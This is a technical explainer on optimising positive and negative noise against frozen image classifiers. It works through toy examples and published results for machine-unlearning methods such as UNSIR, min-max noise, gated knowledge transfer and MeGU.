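# Learned noise patterns for steering a frozen network: positive and negative noise optimised against a fixed model

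## How a noise pattern is optimised while the network stays fixed

A neural network that classifies images turns an array of pixel values into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the probabilities fit the labels of the training images. The same procedure can then hold the weights fixed and adjust the input in small steps until the network produces the desired output. The resulting array is the same size as the input and often looks like static. It is called learned noise, and the network with fixed weights is called a frozen network.

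Positive noise lowers the loss for a chosen label, so the network answers with that label. Negative noise, often called error-maximising noise, raises that loss, so the network avoids the label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) optimised images against a fixed network to picture what it had learned about a class. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) trained negative noise to erase a class from a classifier. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later used positive and negative noise together to make a trained classifier forget part of its training data.

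### One loss, two gradients

The last layer of a classifier f outputs a raw score, or logit, for each of K classes, written z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(z_j). The loss measures how badly the output fits a label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, which is 0 when p_y is 1, about 1.10 when p_y is 1/3, and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01.

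A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. In ordinary training those numbers are the weights θ, and ∇_θ L has one entry per weight. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇_x L, has one entry per pixel value. Back-propagation, the algorithm that carries derivatives backwards through the layers, can compute either gradient. Simonyan and colleagues describe their method as the training procedure with the image in place of the weights. Both gradients start from the same term at the output. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, give it as p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with 1 at label y and 0 elsewhere.

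For a linear classifier with logits z = Wx, the weight gradient is (p − e_y)xᵀ, so each of its rows is a multiple of the input. The input gradient is Wᵀ(p − e_y), the probability-weighted average of the weight rows minus the row for label y. Apart from its starting values, a noise pattern optimised without images is therefore built from the weights.

Write N for the noise and η for the step size. Descent produces positive noise for label y:

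N ← N − η ∇_N L(f(N), y)

Ascent produces negative noise for label y:

N ← N + η ∇_N L(f(N), y)

Gradient descent and ascent differ only in the sign of the update. Descent moves the network's output towards a particular class, while ascent only moves it away from that class, so the noise that ascent produces depends on the other classes.

### Three classes, worked through

For example, suppose a classifier takes pairs of numbers as input and has three classes with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The noise starts at (0, 0), where each class has probability one third. The aim is to find negative noise for class 1, using a step size of 1.

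The three rows average to (0, 0), so subtracting the first row gives a gradient of (−1, 0). One ascent step moves the noise to (−1, 0). The logits there are −1, 0 and 1, which gives class 3 a probability of 0.67. The gradient at this point is about (−1.58, −0.42), so the second step moves the noise to about (−2.58, −0.42) and raises the probability of class 3 to 0.96.

| Ascent steps on class 1 | Noise N | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Loss for class 1 |
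|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.41 |
| 2 | (−2.58, −0.42) | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 5.61 |
| 3 | (−4.54, −1.35) | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 10.43 |

The objective does not target class 3, but class 3 ends up with the highest probability because its row points away from the row of class 1. A step against (1, 0) leaves the logit of class 2 unchanged and raises that of class 3. As the probability of class 3 nears 1, the gradient approaches the third row minus the first, (−2, −1). Each further step then moves away from class 1 and towards class 3, so the negative noise for class 1 also acts as positive noise for class 3.

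Descent on class 1 behaves differently. The first step gives (1, 0) and a probability of 0.67. The second step is less than half as long and gives about (1.42, −0.15) and 0.79. The −0.15 raises the probability of class 1 only by lowering the logit of class 2. Simonyan and colleagues expected this side effect in real networks, where a class can gain probability because the scores of other classes fall. They maximised the raw score of the class instead, and report that images optimised for the probability looked less striking.

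Unlike in the linear example, the effective weight rows of a deep network change from one input to the next. A negative noise may therefore push predictions towards one class or towards several in turn, and which happens has to be measured.

### Why ascent needs a brake

Cross-entropy is bounded below by zero but has no upper bound, since −log p goes to infinity as p falls towards 0. *BLADE* (2026), on unlearning in language models, contrasts this with its own bounded loss. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) attributes exploding gradients to the derivative with respect to the probability, which is −1/p. The derivative with respect to the logits stays finite, but it doesn't shrink to zero under ascent as it does under descent. Garg and colleagues show that under ascent it tends to e_j − e_y, where j is the class that takes over. The objective therefore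 has no stationary point at which the optimiser could stop, as *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) notes. According to *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the divergence can be linear in the number of steps. The small classifier's loss also grows roughly linearly, by about 5 a step from the third step on.

All of these works concern ascent on weights, and their results do not automatically carry over to noise. Garg and colleagues prove that logits can grow without bound only if the last layer's weights or the gradients also grow. In a frozen network the last layer's weights are fixed, so the logits can grow without bound only if the activations feeding that layer do. Whether noise can cause this depends on the architecture. In a linear classifier, a larger input is enough. In a network that normalises its activations just before the last layer, as many transformers do, the logits are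 bounded, and so is the loss, even though cross-entropy is unbounded as a function of the probability.

Runaway ascent on an input spoils only the noise, because the network's weights stay fixed. When *Crossing the Margin Cliff* applied plain ascent to a language model's weights instead, the model's utility score fell to 0.000 and it produced gibberish.

To keep the noise from growing too large, Tarun and colleagues add a penalty on its size. They start from random values and minimise −L(f(N), y) + λ‖N‖, with λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, they write, the model would come to associate large pixel values as such with the class when it is later trained on the noise. They also varied λ from 0 to 10 while erasing one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the erased class was 0 in every run. Accuracy on the other classes was 67.03% without a penalty and between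 68.34% and 71.47% with one in the network ResNet18. In a second network, AllCNN, it was 76.07% without a penalty and between 74.28% and 78.21% with one. The penalty thus had a modest benefit in ResNet18 and no clear benefit in AllCNN, though some of the difference may be chance, since the figures do not rise or fall steadily with λ.

The form of the penalty deserves more attention than its weight. Tarun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the plain norm ‖N‖ in their formulas, whereas Simonyan and colleagues subtract the squared norm. In the three-class example, the loss eventually rises by √5, about 2.24, for each unit of length. A plain-norm penalty with λ = 0.1 lowers that rate by only 0.1, so the noise still grows without bound. A squared penalty with the same λ stops the growth at a length of about 11. With the plain norm and a small λ, the number of steps may therefore be the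 real limit on the noise's length. Tarun and colleagues report that 40 steps on ResNet18 took 1.1 seconds.

The other way to restrain the noise is to set a hard limit on it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) fixes a set of allowed changes to an image, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than ε. Each iteration of its projected ascent takes a step along the sign of the input gradient, then moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Within the limit, the loss rises and levels off after a few iterations. For each of five images, runs from 100,000 random starting points reached tightly clustered final losses, although the perturbations lay far apart.

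If such a limit restricts each entry of N in the three-class example to values between −1 and 1, signed ascent on class 1 goes to (−1, 0), then to (−1, −1), and stays there, with class 3 at 0.91. Signed descent on class 3 and signed ascent on class 2 end at the same corner. All three objectives produce the same array, so no one could tell from the array alone which objective was used.

### Choices that separate the later cases

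Methods differ in what they feed the network while training the noise. Tarun and colleagues feed in the noise alone, so the loss is L(f(N), y). Mądry and colleagues add the noise to an image x and compute L(f(x + N), y). Wang and colleagues train the noise alone but add it to images afterwards. This difference between training and use matters even in a linear classifier. The classifier in our example assigns the input (3, 0) to class 1 with a probability of 0.95. When the two-step negative noise from the table is added, which alone gives class 3 a probability of 0.96, the classifier still predicts class 1, with a probability of 0.48. In a deep network, the effects of the image and the noise on the logits do not even add up, so success with the noise alone guarantees little about the combined input.

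Methods also differ in how many inputs share a pattern. Mądry and colleagues compute a new one for each image, Tarun and colleagues learn noise for each class, and universal perturbations are single patterns for all images. Wang and colleagues index their noises by image, but their formula uses only the image's labels. Two images with the same pair of labels therefore get noises that differ only because of their random starts.

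In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues argue that a pattern optimised for one image may reflect the quirks of that image, and that sharing a pattern across images changes what it can show. They optimise the shared pattern on 256 images at a time, pushing all of them towards one target label and keeping the pattern's length to at most 10. The basic search stops once the average probability of the target reaches 0.8.

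Simonyan and colleagues and Jalwana and colleagues leave the weights unchanged after optimising the pattern, since the pattern is itself the result. Tarun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues then train the network with the noise among its inputs. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, describes a related method called GKT, which uses error-minimising noise in place of the training data that the model should keep. Mądry and colleagues alternate between optimising the perturbation to maximise the loss and updating the weights to minimise it. Once the weights change, the effect of stored noise that was optimised against the old weights is an open question.

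### The vocabulary of unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data form the retain set. The forget set may be a whole class, a sub-class or a scatter of individual images. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone removes the forget set's influence exactly, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes, but often takes too much compute to be practical. Methods that need less compute are therefore judged against this retrained model.

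Tarun and colleagues object to calling the retrained model the only standard. After their method erased one class from ResNet18, the network's weights were at a distance of 185 from the retrained model's, while the retrained model's were only 82 from the original's. Even so, the network scored 0% on the erased class and was slow to relearn it. They conclude that many different settings of the weights can count as successful forgetting. This is a persuasive argument against comparing weights, but it doesn't apply to comparing outputs, and they themselves compare their model's predictions on the forgotten class with those of the retrained model.

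Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Wang and colleagues treat a low score on the forget set as a good result. For "rocket", one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, they report a score of 96.61% for the original ResNet18, 8.06% for the retrained model and 0.00% for their own. When the forget set is 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the same three scores are 76.53%, 74.42% and 34.04%. The retrained model was never trained on those images, so its score is presumably high because the retain set contains plenty of similar ones. If the aim is to behave as if the data had never been there, 34.04% is too low, even if it is good for privacy. Tarun and colleagues leave out membership inference, citing published doubts about its reliability, and instead count how many rounds of training the model needs to recover the forgotten class.

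### What "feature" can mean

Much of the argument over learned noise turns on whether it contains features of a class, and the word has at least three uses.

In research on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors), a feature is a pattern that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines it as a function f that computes a number from the input x. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robust is called non-robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) restates these definitions. A feature need not be recognisable to humans. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs"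 for perturbations that fool a network by exploiting a blind spot of one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any predictive feature.

People who study the inside of networks usually use "feature" to mean a direction, or a larger subspace, in a layer's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adopts this purely geometric definition and leaves whether a given feature means anything to a person to further evidence. Others, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), use the word only for a geometric structure that corresponds to a concept people can interpret.

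In its narrowest, everyday use, "feature" means a property that a person would name, such as fur or wheels. This report calls that a semantic feature. Studies have found that activation directions and semantic features do not always correspond. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people described the features of vision models and rated their own confidence, and their descriptions of some features were neither confident nor accurate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many features in language models whose automatic labels did not match what the features did.

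Wang and colleagues move between these uses. They suppose that each class has a set of feature patterns, that the patterns two classes share are the "associated features", and that the rest are unique to each class. They illustrate this with semantic features, using a dinosaur and a wolf that share some traits. However, the objective that produces their noise specifies only a label and a loss, so it can favour a predictive pattern or a blind spot as readily as a semantic feature such as fur. Jalwana and colleagues do claim that shapes people can recognise emerge, including patterns for the class "nail", but they used many images and one target label, and their evidence is pictures that the reader judges by eye.

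The three-class example has the same ambiguity. The noise (−2.58, −0.42) is a direction that moves the output to class 3. Whether it is also a predictive pattern depends on where the real members of class 3 lie, which cannot be determined from the weights alone. It would be a semantic feature only if its coordinates stood for something a person could name.

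## Error-maximising noise that makes a classifier forget a class

If a person asks a company to remove their face from a face-recognition model and the company deletes the photographs at once, the model can still recognise the face, but the company has no images left to guide the unlearning. Tarun and colleagues call this the zero-glance setting, in which the unlearning procedure may use part of the retain set but no images of the class to be forgotten. Their method, UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair), uses negative noise in place of the missing images.

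### Impair and repair

The procedure starts by optimising negative noise for the forget class while the weights stay frozen. For CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues optimise one batch of 256 noise arrays and make 20 copies of it, which gives 5,120 noise samples. They combine these with 9,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of the nine retained classes.

The weights are then free to change. In the impair phase, the network trains on this mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a deliberately high learning rate of 0.02. In the repair phase, it trains for another epoch on the photographs alone, at a learning rate of 0.01. To remove several classes, the method learns noise for each one separately but runs the impair and repair phases only once. Forgetting one class takes less than four seconds on a single graphics processor.

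The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Faces" is a set of 100 people's photographs.

| Network and data | Classes forgotten | Retained, before | Retained, after | Retained, retrained model | Forgotten, before | Forgotten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 77.86 | 71.06 | 78.32 | 81.01 | 0 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.64 | 73.90 | 85.90 | 91.02 | 0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 79.36 | 82.86 | 91.39 | 77.58 | 0 |
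| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 78.68 | 75.36 | 78.37 | 83.00 | 0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 60 | 76.96 | 75.51 | 83.62 | 80.31 | 0.47 |
| ResNet18, faces | 1 | 80.63 | 72.79 | 80.42 | 94.00 | 3.00 |
| Vision transformer, faces | 20 | 91.52 | 85.21 | 93.70 | 91.30 | 26.00 |

The convolutional networks forget almost completely but lose several points of accuracy on the other classes. When the network forgets seven classes, its accuracy rises from 79.36% to 82.86%, but this is not really a gain, because it then has only three classes to tell apart and the retrained model reaches 91.39%. The transformer still recognises about a quarter of the images of the 20 people it should have forgotten.

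Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. For what appears to be the same AllCNN setting, Tarun and colleagues report 73.90% in one experiment and 76.16% in another. For ResNet18 with 1,000 photographs per class, they report 71.06% and 67.05%.

Fine-tuning ResNet18 on retained data alone, without any noise, lowered accuracy on the forget class from 81.01% to 24.55%. However, the fine-tuned network quickly relearned the class. With further training on 500 random training images per epoch, it recovered the class in 8 epochs, compared with 77 for the retrained model and 90 for the UNSIR network. The UNSIR network also spread its predictions for the forgotten class over the retained classes, much as the retrained model did. These results describe only the networks' outputs, and *ESC* (2025) warns that forgotten knowledge can remain usable in a network's internal features.

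### Separate samples or noisy photographs

In UNSIR's impair phase, the network trains on the union of the retained photographs and the noise, as Tarun and colleagues write, so each noise array is a separate example. Wang and colleagues incorrectly write the training data as xᵢ + N with label yᵢ, which would mean that the noise is added to a retained photograph that keeps its own label.

The separate noise samples are labelled as the forget class. Tarun and colleagues imply this but give no formula for it. They say that the goal is to correlate the noise with the forget class's label. They also add the size penalty because they worry about large pixel values, which makes sense only if the noise carries that label. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same four researchers, calls the noise arrays "anti-samples" for the class and says that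 the model also sees retained data.

The two versions change the weights very differently. In a linear classifier, a training step with learning rate η subtracts η(p − e_y)xᵀ from the weights. Under UNSIR, the input is N and the label is the forget class f. The network gives f almost no probability on N, so row f changes by almost ηN. In the added version, the input is x + N and the label is a retained class, so row f changes by −ηp_f(x + N). If the noise works as intended, p_f is close to zero and the row hardly changes.

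For the three-class classifier from the previous section, the negative noise for class 1 was about (−2.58, −0.42). The table shows the probability of the correct class for three inputs, before and after one weight update with a learning rate of 0.5. The UNSIR step trains on the noise alone with label 1, while the other step trains on the noise added to (0, 3) with label 2.

| Input | Correct class | Original weights | After the UNSIR step | After the added-noise step |
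|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| (−2, −2) | 3 | 0.995 | 0.52 | 0.995 |

The UNSIR step destroys the classifier's performance on class 1. The added-noise step preserves it and slightly improves performance on class 2, as one might expect from training on noisy inputs with correct labels. In a deep network, the added-noise step could still disturb layers that all classes share, but none of its training examples would have the forget class as their label. If Wang and colleagues followed their own formula in their comparison with UNSIR, they tested a method other than UNSIR.

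### Why the class disappears

In the linear case, the classifier forgets class 1 because training on the negative noise with label 1 pulls that class's weight row towards the noise, from (1, 0) to about (−0.28, −0.21). Increasing the first input coordinate used to raise the score for class 1 and now lowers it.

Accuracy on class 3 also falls, from 0.995 to 0.52. The noise lies in a region of input space that the classifier labels class 3, and the update trains it to output class 1 there. The training mixture includes retained photographs to limit this kind of damage.

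This explanation does not carry over unchanged to a deep network. In a ResNet, the last layer receives h(x), the averages of non-negative activations on input x. Updating that layer on noise N with label f changes the logit of f on a real image x by η(1 − p_f) h(N)·h(x), which is zero or positive. This update alone cannot lower the forget class's logit on its own photographs, so the forgetting must have another cause.

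One possible source is the earlier layers. Standardised pixel values can be negative, so the reversal in the linear example can still happen near the input. The other is the retained photographs, and the gradient formula suggests the following sequence:

1. The noise raises the logit of f on noise, and to a lesser extent on any photograph that activates some of the same features.
2. Retained photographs now receive some probability for f. Their own labels contradict this, so training lowers the weights from photograph-like features to f.
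3. Photographs of f would push those weights back up, but the training data contain none. The label ends up attached to noise, and real images of f go to the retained classes.

An experiment by Tarun and colleagues that varied the number of retained photographs fits this sequence. With 1,000 photographs per class, the impair phase alone left accuracy at 0.69% on the forget class and 66.22% on the others. With 50 per class, it left accuracy at 43.43% on the forget class and 13.95% on the others. If the noise set stayed the same size, that run used 5,120 noise samples and 450 photographs, so most of the training examples carried the forget class's label. The repair phase, which uses photographs but no noise, then lowered accuracy on the forget class to 0.89% and raised it to 34.81% on the others. This doesn't prove the sequence, but it is evidence against the idea that the noise alone erases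 the class.

### Replacing the retained images with noise as well

Chundawat and colleagues study a zero-shot setting, in which the procedure doesn't have the retained photographs either, only the trained network and the name of the class to forget. They propose two methods, which later summaries sometimes treat as one.

The simpler method is error minimisation-maximisation noise, or min-max noise. It makes negative noise for the forget class, as UNSIR does, and positive noise for every retained class. Each class gets 256 noise arrays, optimised for 400 steps. The network then trains on both kinds of noise for one to three impair steps, depending on the dataset. The method drops the repair phase because, without real data, it failed to improve accuracy on the retained classes.

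The stated reason for using positive noise is that real images of a class have a low loss, so arrays with a low loss should be able to replace them. But many arrays with a low loss look nothing like photographs. Training on these arrays preserves the network's answers on them, and preserves its answers on photographs only to the extent that the arrays and photographs activate the same features.

*Gated knowledge transfer* (GKT), the other method, trains a new network instead of editing the original. The original serves as a frozen teacher, and the new network, the student, has the same design but starts from random weights. A third network, the generator, produces inputs on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible. A filter discards every generated input for which the teacher's forget-class probability is 0.01 or more. The student learns to match the teacher on the rest, so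 in principle it never learns the forget class.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when each method is used to make a classifier forget one class. The figure before the slash is for the retained classes, and the figure after it is for the forget class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Network and data | Original | Min-max noise | Gated transfer |
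|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.05 / 87.49 | 20.48 / 5.11 | 81.97 / 0 |
| AllCNN, SVHN | 94.52 / 95.16 | 72.92 / 42.32 | 92.43 / 0 |
| AllCNN, MNIST | 97.84 / 99.61 | 10.57 / 0 | 97.12 / 0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 59.80 / 65.25 | 55.32 / 23.98 | 41.32 / 0 |
| LeNet, SVHN | 85.69 / 81.42 | 81.80 / 89.73 | 78.27 / 0 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.15 / 99.59 | 96.96 / 99.37 | 95.79 / 0 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 84.83 / 88.50 | 10.85 / 0 | 56.83 / 0 |
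| ResNet9, SVHN | 82.76 / 87.11 | 53.75 / 49.65 | 39.44 / 0 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 98.57 / 99.10 | 12.32 / 0 | 94.57 / 0 |

Min-max noise never erases the forget class while preserving accuracy on the retained classes. In the four runs where it nearly or completely erases the forget class, accuracy on the retained classes falls to between 10% and 21%, while always predicting the same retained class would score about 11%. When the network stays accurate on the retained classes, it usually keeps much of its accuracy on the forget class too. With LeNet on SVHN, accuracy on the forget class rose. Chundawat and colleagues treat the method as a baseline and attribute its poor results to the quality of the noise.

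Gated transfer does much better than min-max noise with AllCNN, though less consistently with other networks. The paper claims that gated transfer also keeps accuracy on retained classes much closer to the original on LeNet and ResNet9, but min-max noise has the higher retained-class accuracy in four of those six comparisons. In those four, min-max noise caused far less forgetting, so gated transfer is still arguably the better method.

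Deciding when to stop training is a more serious problem. Once the student has learned the retained classes, its outputs differ from the teacher's mainly on the forget class, and some information about that class gets past the filter. In one MNIST run, accuracy on the forget class rose sharply after about 250 epochs. Chundawat and colleagues therefore report the checkpoint with the best retained accuracy among those that still score 0% on the forget class. Choosing that checkpoint requires real images from both the retained and forget classes, which the zero-shot setting rules out.

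*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) also addresses unlearning when the retained data is unavailable. It uses adversarial samples in place of that data and restricts the weight changes to a chosen subspace, so that unlearning does less damage to the other classes.

### Results from other groups

*MUBox* tested UNSIR on a ResNet-18 with 93.24% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the hyperparameters from the original paper. After UNSIR, the network still classified 70.46% of the forget class's training images correctly, compared with 0% for the retrained model. Accuracy on the retained training images stayed at 100%.

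Overall test accuracy makes this result look better than it is. UNSIR scored 89.21% and the retrained model 84.15%, but the test set includes the forgotten class, which the retrained model always gets wrong. In *MUBox*'s membership tests of the UNSIR network, a test based on confidence classed 88.42% of the forget images as never seen in training, while one based on whether the answer was correct classed only 29.54% that way. UNSIR seems to have lowered the network's confidence on the class without changing most of its answers.

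*MUBox* doesn't isolate why its result differs from the original 0%. One plausible reason is the starting network. Tarun and colleagues used a ResNet18 with about 78% accuracy on the retained classes, and a single epoch at the same learning rate may not be enough to remove a class from a network that fits its training data perfectly.

For GKT, *MUBox* reports 9.80% test accuracy and 11.08% on retained training images, which amounts to collapse, so the 0% on the forget class means very little. It is also unclear which method failed, because *MUBox* gives the name GKT to a description of min-max noise. The running times suggest gated transfer. The run took about a fifth of the time of full retraining and roughly 25 times as long as UNSIR, which would fit a student trained from scratch. *Jellyfish* (2026) lists the two methods separately, but says the positive noise is used for repair, the phase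 that Chundawat and colleagues left out.

*Supplementary Materials for CLUE* (2026), which accompanies a method for unlearning on mobile devices, reports a newer comparison that used UNSIR without the repair phase because the setting excludes retained data. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer still classified 99.15% of class 0 images correctly after unlearning, and 98.02% of class 6 images in a separate run. ResNet-20, a smaller network, had 0.02% accuracy on class 0 but only 13.22% on the retained classes. On CIFAR-100, the transformer still had 26.22% accuracy on one forgotten class, while its accuracy on retained training images fell to 41.99%.

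These results are poor, but they come from a truncated version of the method. The highest learning rate tried was also only 0.001, a twentieth of the rate Tarun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The comparison still supports the view that UNSIR depends heavily on real photographs.

The ResNet-20 result fits poorly with the sequence proposed above, in which too much noise should make the network predict the forget class too often. Instead, the network almost never predicted that class for images belonging to it. The label on the noise, which the supplement doesn't specify, might explain the difference. Batch normalisation might too, because it rescales activations using running averages that training on noise can distort. The supplement mentions this effect as a possible problem in another of its baselines.

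### Damage to classes that resemble the target

Wang and colleagues object that error-maximising noise does not distinguish patterns unique to the forget class from patterns that the class shares with others. Training on the noise may therefore damage the retained classes that look most like the forget class. For instance, making a network forget "automobile" should reduce its accuracy on "truck" more than on "frog".

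The gradients suggest a plausible mechanism for this objection. Take a linear layer h = Ax just before the last one, and let j be the class that dominates the prediction on the noise. A training step on the noise with label f changes A by about η(w_f − w_j)Nᵀ, where w_f and w_j are the last-layer rows for the two classes. This shifts the internal features of any image x by η(N·x)(w_f − w_j). For an image of f, N·x tends to be negative, so its features move away from w_f and towards w_j. If f is the car class, a truck image that shares many input patterns with cars has its features shifted in a similar way, and its truck score also falls if the truck row resembles w_f.

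Classes unlike the target can also lose accuracy, though for a different reason than related classes, and the objection leaves them out. In the three-class example, the noise reduced accuracy on class 3, the class least like the target, because the noise lay in that class's region.

The figures from Tarun and colleagues give only a hint about which effect dominates, because they average accuracy over all retained classes. When ResNet18 forgot a single class, its accuracy on the retained classes fell by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. In the CIFAR-100 run, the learning rate for the earlier layers during the impair phase was a hundredth of the rate for the last layer, which should protect shared patterns. But that network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and this alone could account for the smaller loss. Determining which effect dominates would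 require comparing each retained class's change in accuracy with its similarity to the forgotten class.

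## A positive and a negative noise used together

Wang and colleagues designed MeGU, short for machine-guided unlearning, to limit the damage that negative noise does to classes resembling the forgotten one. Some tables in their preprint call the method MaGA. Unlike UNSIR, MeGU needs the images in the forget set. It gives each of these images a wrong label and adds a mixture of two learned noises, a positive noise for the wrong label and a negative noise for the true one. The network then trains on the altered images and ordinary retained images.

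Chundawat and colleagues had already paired the two kinds of noise in their min-max method, where each noise array was a separate training example with its own label. MeGU adds both noises to the same photograph and gives the result a single label, which is never the class to be forgotten.

### Choosing the wrong label

Wang and colleagues call the wrong label the perturbing label. They want it close enough to the true class that the network can learn it without much disruption, but not so close that the network retains the old class. They measure closeness with MMICL, a language model that also accepts images.

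The prompt for a class such as "wolf" first shows a photograph of a wolf with the statement that this is a wolf, answered "True", and then a photograph of something else with the same statement, answered "False". It ends with the query image, perhaps a dinosaur, and leaves the answer open. MMICL's confidence in "True" is the similarity between that image and the class "wolf". Averaging over ten images of class k gives S_kl, the similarity of class k to class l. CIFAR-100 requires 100,000 such queries, but they only have to be run once because later unlearning requests can reuse the resulting small matrix.

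Dividing the similarities of class k by their sum gives a column t_k, and the columns together form a matrix T. For a forget image x of class k, the method then ranks all classes by the entries of

R = T · (Ĩ_k f(x))

where f(x) holds the frozen network's probabilities and Ĩ_k is the identity matrix with the entry for class k set to zero. The perturbing label is the class at rank ⌊Kτ⌋, with τ = 0.3. That is the third of ten classes in CIFAR-10 and the thirtieth of a hundred in CIFAR-100. A class at rank thirty may not have much in common with the original.

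R is the sum of p_j(x) t_j over all classes j other than k. Oddly, this gives zero weight to the column t_k, which records how much images of class k resemble the other classes. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a rocket 98% for "rocket", 1.5% for "bottle" and 0.5% for "skyscraper". The ranking then depends on what bottles and skyscrapers resemble, with bottles counting three times as much, and MMICL's answers about rockets are ignored. Class k can still appear in the ranking because other classes may resemble it, so the formula taken literally could return the true label, though the code may prevent this.

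Wang and colleagues argue against using the network's own second guess as the perturbing label. They say an overconfident network concentrates its remaining probability on very few labels, so an entire class might end up under one wrong label. They plot their perturbing labels for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10 and find them fairly evenly spread. However, NatMU, the method in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), gets a spread of labels without a second model. It takes the network's top four classes other than the true one and makes one training example for each. Wang and colleagues compare their labels with random ones but not with the network's own top guesses, so it is unclear how much MMICL contributes.

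### Making and mixing the noises

For a forget image with true label y and perturbing label y_p, the positive noise minimises L(f(N), y_p) + λ‖N‖. The negative noise minimises −L(f(N), y) + λ‖N‖, as in UNSIR. In both objectives, the network's input is the noise alone, without any image.

The formulas give each image its own pair of noises, but in practice Wang and colleagues make the noises in batches for each class, 256 arrays at a time for ResNet18 and 64 for the vision transformer. They pick arrays at random from these batches for the forget images. Forgetting one class requires a batch of negative noise for that class and a batch of positive noise for every perturbing label that occurs. They report that smaller batches also work. They make the noises before fine-tuning starts and reuse them throughout, even though fine-tuning changes the weights.

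The noise added to an image is

N = αN_pos + (1 − α)N_neg

with α = 0.7. The image itself keeps its full strength. Fine-tuning uses the altered forget images and 10,000 retained images with their true labels, for three epochs with ResNet18 and five with the transformer. The learning rates are low, 0.0003 and 0.00005.

Each noise's share of the mixture depends on its length as well as its weight, so α = 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the mixture is positive noise. The lengths can differ because descent slows down as the loss approaches zero, whereas ascent does not. In the three-class example from the earlier sections, with a step size of 1, three steps produce a positive noise of length 1.71 and a negative noise of length 4.73. After weighting, their lengths are 1.20 and 1.42, so the negative noise is the larger part. After a single step, both have length 1 before weighting, so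 the positive noise is the larger part. The preprint's table of settings lists a learning rate of 0.1 for the noise but no number of steps or final lengths, so readers can't tell which noise was larger after weighting in the experiments.

### The pressure on the weights

The mixture's effect on a training step can also be calculated exactly for the toy classifier. This result is not from the preprint.

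The classifier's weight rows for classes 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). One descent step from (0, 0) gives (0, 1) as positive noise for class 2, and one ascent step gives (−1, 0) as negative noise for class 1. With α = 0.7, they mix to (−0.3, 0.7). The classifier assigns the image (2, 0) to class 1 with a probability of 0.87, so relabelling it as class 2 gives a loss of 2.14. Adding the mixture changes the image to (1.7, 0.7) and lowers the loss to 1.33.

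The lower loss makes the new label easier to learn, but the images that the network has to classify later carry no noise. What matters for forgetting is how the training step changes the answer on the clean image x. A step with learning rate η lowers the lead of class 1 over class 2 on that image by

η (1 + p₁ − p₂) (x + N)·x

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes on the noisy input. Without noise, the terms after η are 1.75 and 4. With the mixture they are 1.46 and 3.4, so the pressure to forget is 29% weaker. The term in p₁ and p₂ shrinks because the noisy input already has a higher probability for class 2. The product (x + N)·x shrinks because the negative noise cancels part of the image.

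The next table shows the effects of the two noises separately. Each row shows one training step on (2, 0) plus the given noise, with label 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The last column gives the probability of class 1 on the clean image after that step, which was 0.87 before.

| Noise added in training | Loss for class 2 before the step | Class 1 on the clean image after the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.18 |
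| Positive only, (0, 1) | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| Mixture, (−0.3, 0.7) | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| Negative only, (−1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.63 |

All three noises reduce the loss by a similar amount, but the clean image keeps much more of its old class when the noise is negative. The negative noise removes half of the image from the training input, so the step makes much smaller changes to the weights that the clean image depends on.

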